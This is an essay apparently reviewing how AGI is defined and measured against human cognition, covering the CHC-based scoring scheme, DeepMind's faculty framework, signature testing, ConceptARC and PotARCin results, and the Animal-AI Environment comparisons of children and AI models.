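Some definitions of AGI take their categories from research on people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses. A system can earn up to ten points in each of ten areas, including knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but none for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, so their scores mainly show how the scale works.

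The definition would be sensible if it were used only to measure breadth. But Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they investigate whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people. The human theory cannot establish that, because it summarises how people differ from one another. If the grouping of abilities may differ between a child and a chimpanzee, we cannot assume that a language model has the human grouping.

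GPT-5's scores for speed show the problem. It got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic speed, and none on the other seven tests, which include reaction time and moving a pointer. It is very fast at some tasks and slow at, or incapable of, others, partly because several of the tests use images or sound. Its total of three out of ten makes it look slow in general. A single measure of speed would not help anyone predict how it will do on an eleventh test.

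Google DeepMind's framework makes a more modest claim. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose giving private tests of each faculty to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people each system outperforms. They say they measure what a system can do, not how it does it, and that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to machines. Many of the tests did not exist yet, so Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a hackathon to build them.

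In one of their examples, a system scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If scores followed a normal curve and each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would do the same. Such a system would be impressively broad, but its profile would not resemble a typical person's.

Researchers would need evidence from machines to show that a human category such as working memory fits them. Across many unrelated models, tests of working memory should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of reasoning or knowledge. The same items should be hard for models and for people, because a model and a person could otherwise get the same total score through different abilities. Training that improves one test of working memory should improve the others more than it improves vocabulary. A model's working-memory score should also predict its result on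 a new working-memory test better than its average score across all tests does.

The evidence so far is not encouraging. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower factors in AI benchmarks, but their analysis gave impossible results. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who also led the work on DeepMind's framework, found three factors that match neither list of ten.

Human categories can still help researchers find gaps in AI capability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model an enormous amount of text to read with each request. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Researchers can test that prediction without assuming that the model has humanlike memory.

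### Errors as evidence of a process

Several processes can produce the same correct answer, so *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking for a process's signature, meaning its characteristic errors, limits and biases. The paper contrasts this with "success-testing", which checks only whether the subject solves the problem. Taylor had complained in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (2015) that a century of success-testing had led to much debate and little progress.

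For example, a subject judging which of two groups of dots is larger could count the dots or estimate the two amounts. Counting takes longer when there are more dots, so comparing 10 with 20 should take longer than comparing 4 with 5. Estimating depends on the ratio between the numbers, so comparing 10 with 20 should be easier, and so faster, because one is twice the other. A subject that always chose correctly could be using either method, but its response times would show which.

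In 2006, Jessica Cantlon and Elizabeth Brannon reported that rhesus monkeys that had learned to order groups of one to nine items could also order groups of up to 30. Their speed and accuracy depended on the ratio between the two numbers being compared. People who did the same task had very similar results. This similarity is much better evidence of a shared process than equal scores would have been, because the task doesn't require mistakes to follow the ratio, and a program that counted every item would not make such mistakes.

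A signature is useful only if rival explanations predict something different. In transitive inference, for example, many subjects do better on items further apart in the order, but both reasoning and simple associative learning can produce this pattern.

A language model may repeat a human mistake that is common in its training text without going through the process that leads people to make it. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing models on new items for which nobody has written down an answer, right or wrong.

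### Rules that models state and rules they use

Beger and colleagues looked for signatures on ConceptARC by asking people and models for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was right, o3 stated the intended rule 73% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% and Claude Sonnet 4 80%. People did so 91% of the time, but that figure leaves out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were wrong, people's rate would be 74%, about the same as o3's. The models probably missed the intended idea more often than people, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

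The unintended rules that models use are also informative. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on every example because a covered shape has parts missing, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid and a shape above it had holes.

A stated rule is only partial evidence of how a model solved a puzzle. With text input, the rules matched the models' own grids in 92–98% of cases, but a model can give a rule that fits its answer without having used it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same class (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only 54–56% of cases. People also saw pictures while the models read numbers, so part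 of the difference between them may come from the format.

The group also ran a test that does not depend on a model's explanations. They replaced the numbers that stand for colours with symbols such as & and %, without changing any puzzle's logic. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the original ARC puzzles, but its score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The symbols may be harder for a model to read, but the drop suggests that some of GPT-5.2's success depended on the usual numbers.

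When the ConceptARC puzzles were presented as pictures, the score instead understated how often o3 found the intended rule. o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but produced the intended rule for 40%. It often got the rule right but the size of the grid or the position of an object wrong.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a follow-up for NeurIPS 2026, tested whether models that solve a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. The models had to write a program for the rule, pick out examples that broke it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the ordinary puzzles, and two Chinese models solved fewer. Depending on the model, they passed all five tests on 21–58% of the puzzles, and on 1–8% of a set of 50 new puzzles.

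Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Unreliability on a single kind of test also contributes. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully passed before, giving it five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it was given one kind of test five times. Testing different uses of a rule finds somewhat more failures, but repeating one kind of test finds most of them.

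*PotARCin* also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the two agreed in only 21% of cases. This number means little, since a wrong answer will usually conflict with a right rule. It would be more useful to know how often a model with the right program fails the other tests, and whether people do the same. The researchers argue that a benchmark is evidence of understanding only if models misunderstand in the way people do, but they did not test people on all five uses. They mostly used low reasoning settings and tested models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

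*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Of the open-weight models tested, the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it had evidently mastered some rules and not others.

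The researchers then examined how the model represented the puzzles internally. They compared puzzles in sets of three, where the first shared a feature with the second but not the third, and measured how often the model's representation of the first was closer to that of the second. Chance would give 50%. The figure reached 73% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. At the same point in the network, it was 65% for puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts. The model seems to group puzzles more by operation than by concepts such as "inside and outside". But ConceptARC's designers chose these concepts, and nobody has checked whether people who solve the puzzles group them that way either. Mondorf and colleagues add that they have not shown that the model relies on this grouping to find its answers.

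### One arena for children and machines

Comparisons between people and machines are easier to interpret when both take the same test in the same form. The Animal-AI Environment makes this possible for tasks from animal research. It is a simulated 3D arena in which a player sees through a virtual camera and moves around to collect food, shown as coloured balls. Its tests cover ten categories: finding food, choosing between foods, getting around obstacles, avoiding danger zones, spatial reasoning, coping with changed appearances, moving after the lights go out, object permanence, number, and causal reasoning.

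In the 2019 competition, entrants could train in the arena but did not see the tests beforehand. Even the best entries passed fewer than half of them. In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children with 30 of the entries on a selection of the tests. The children were better at, among other things, working out where food must be by ruling out the other places. Both groups did badly at using tools. The entries matched the children at navigation but fell behind when the food was out of sight, which a tester could not have seen from a total score alone.

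In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues let language models control the player by writing short commands. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed some of the tasks without special training, but the children did better. Nobody seems to have published results on these tasks for the leading models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that they would do much better at exploring and planning. It is weaker evidence that they would do better at judging distances or following a ball behind a wall, because ARC-AGI-3 uses flat grids.

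### What humanlikeness is useful for

A capability can be general without being humanlike. A program that counts dots exactly can compare any two numbers of dots, and it isn't narrow just because it makes none of the mistakes that monkeys and people make. To find out whether a system can handle new tasks, researchers should give it new tasks. They can't rely on its resemblance to people instead, because a system could pass without resembling people or resemble them and still fail.

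Humanlikeness is useful mainly for predicting where a system will fail. People know from experience what mistakes other people make, and they can use that knowledge to predict a machine's mistakes to the extent that the machine makes the same ones, as it sometimes does. In the transitive-inference experiments by Russin and colleagues, people made more errors when the right answer conflicted with the real weights of the animals being compared. Language models that had to answer immediately usually did worse when an ordering contradicted the facts, which a tester who knew about the human errors could have predicted.

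On ConceptARC, the same approach would have failed. People did worst on the counting puzzles and best on the clean-up puzzles, but o3 did worst on the clean-up puzzles. A supervisor who relied on experience with people would have checked o3's answers to the counting puzzles and trusted its answers to the clean-up puzzles.
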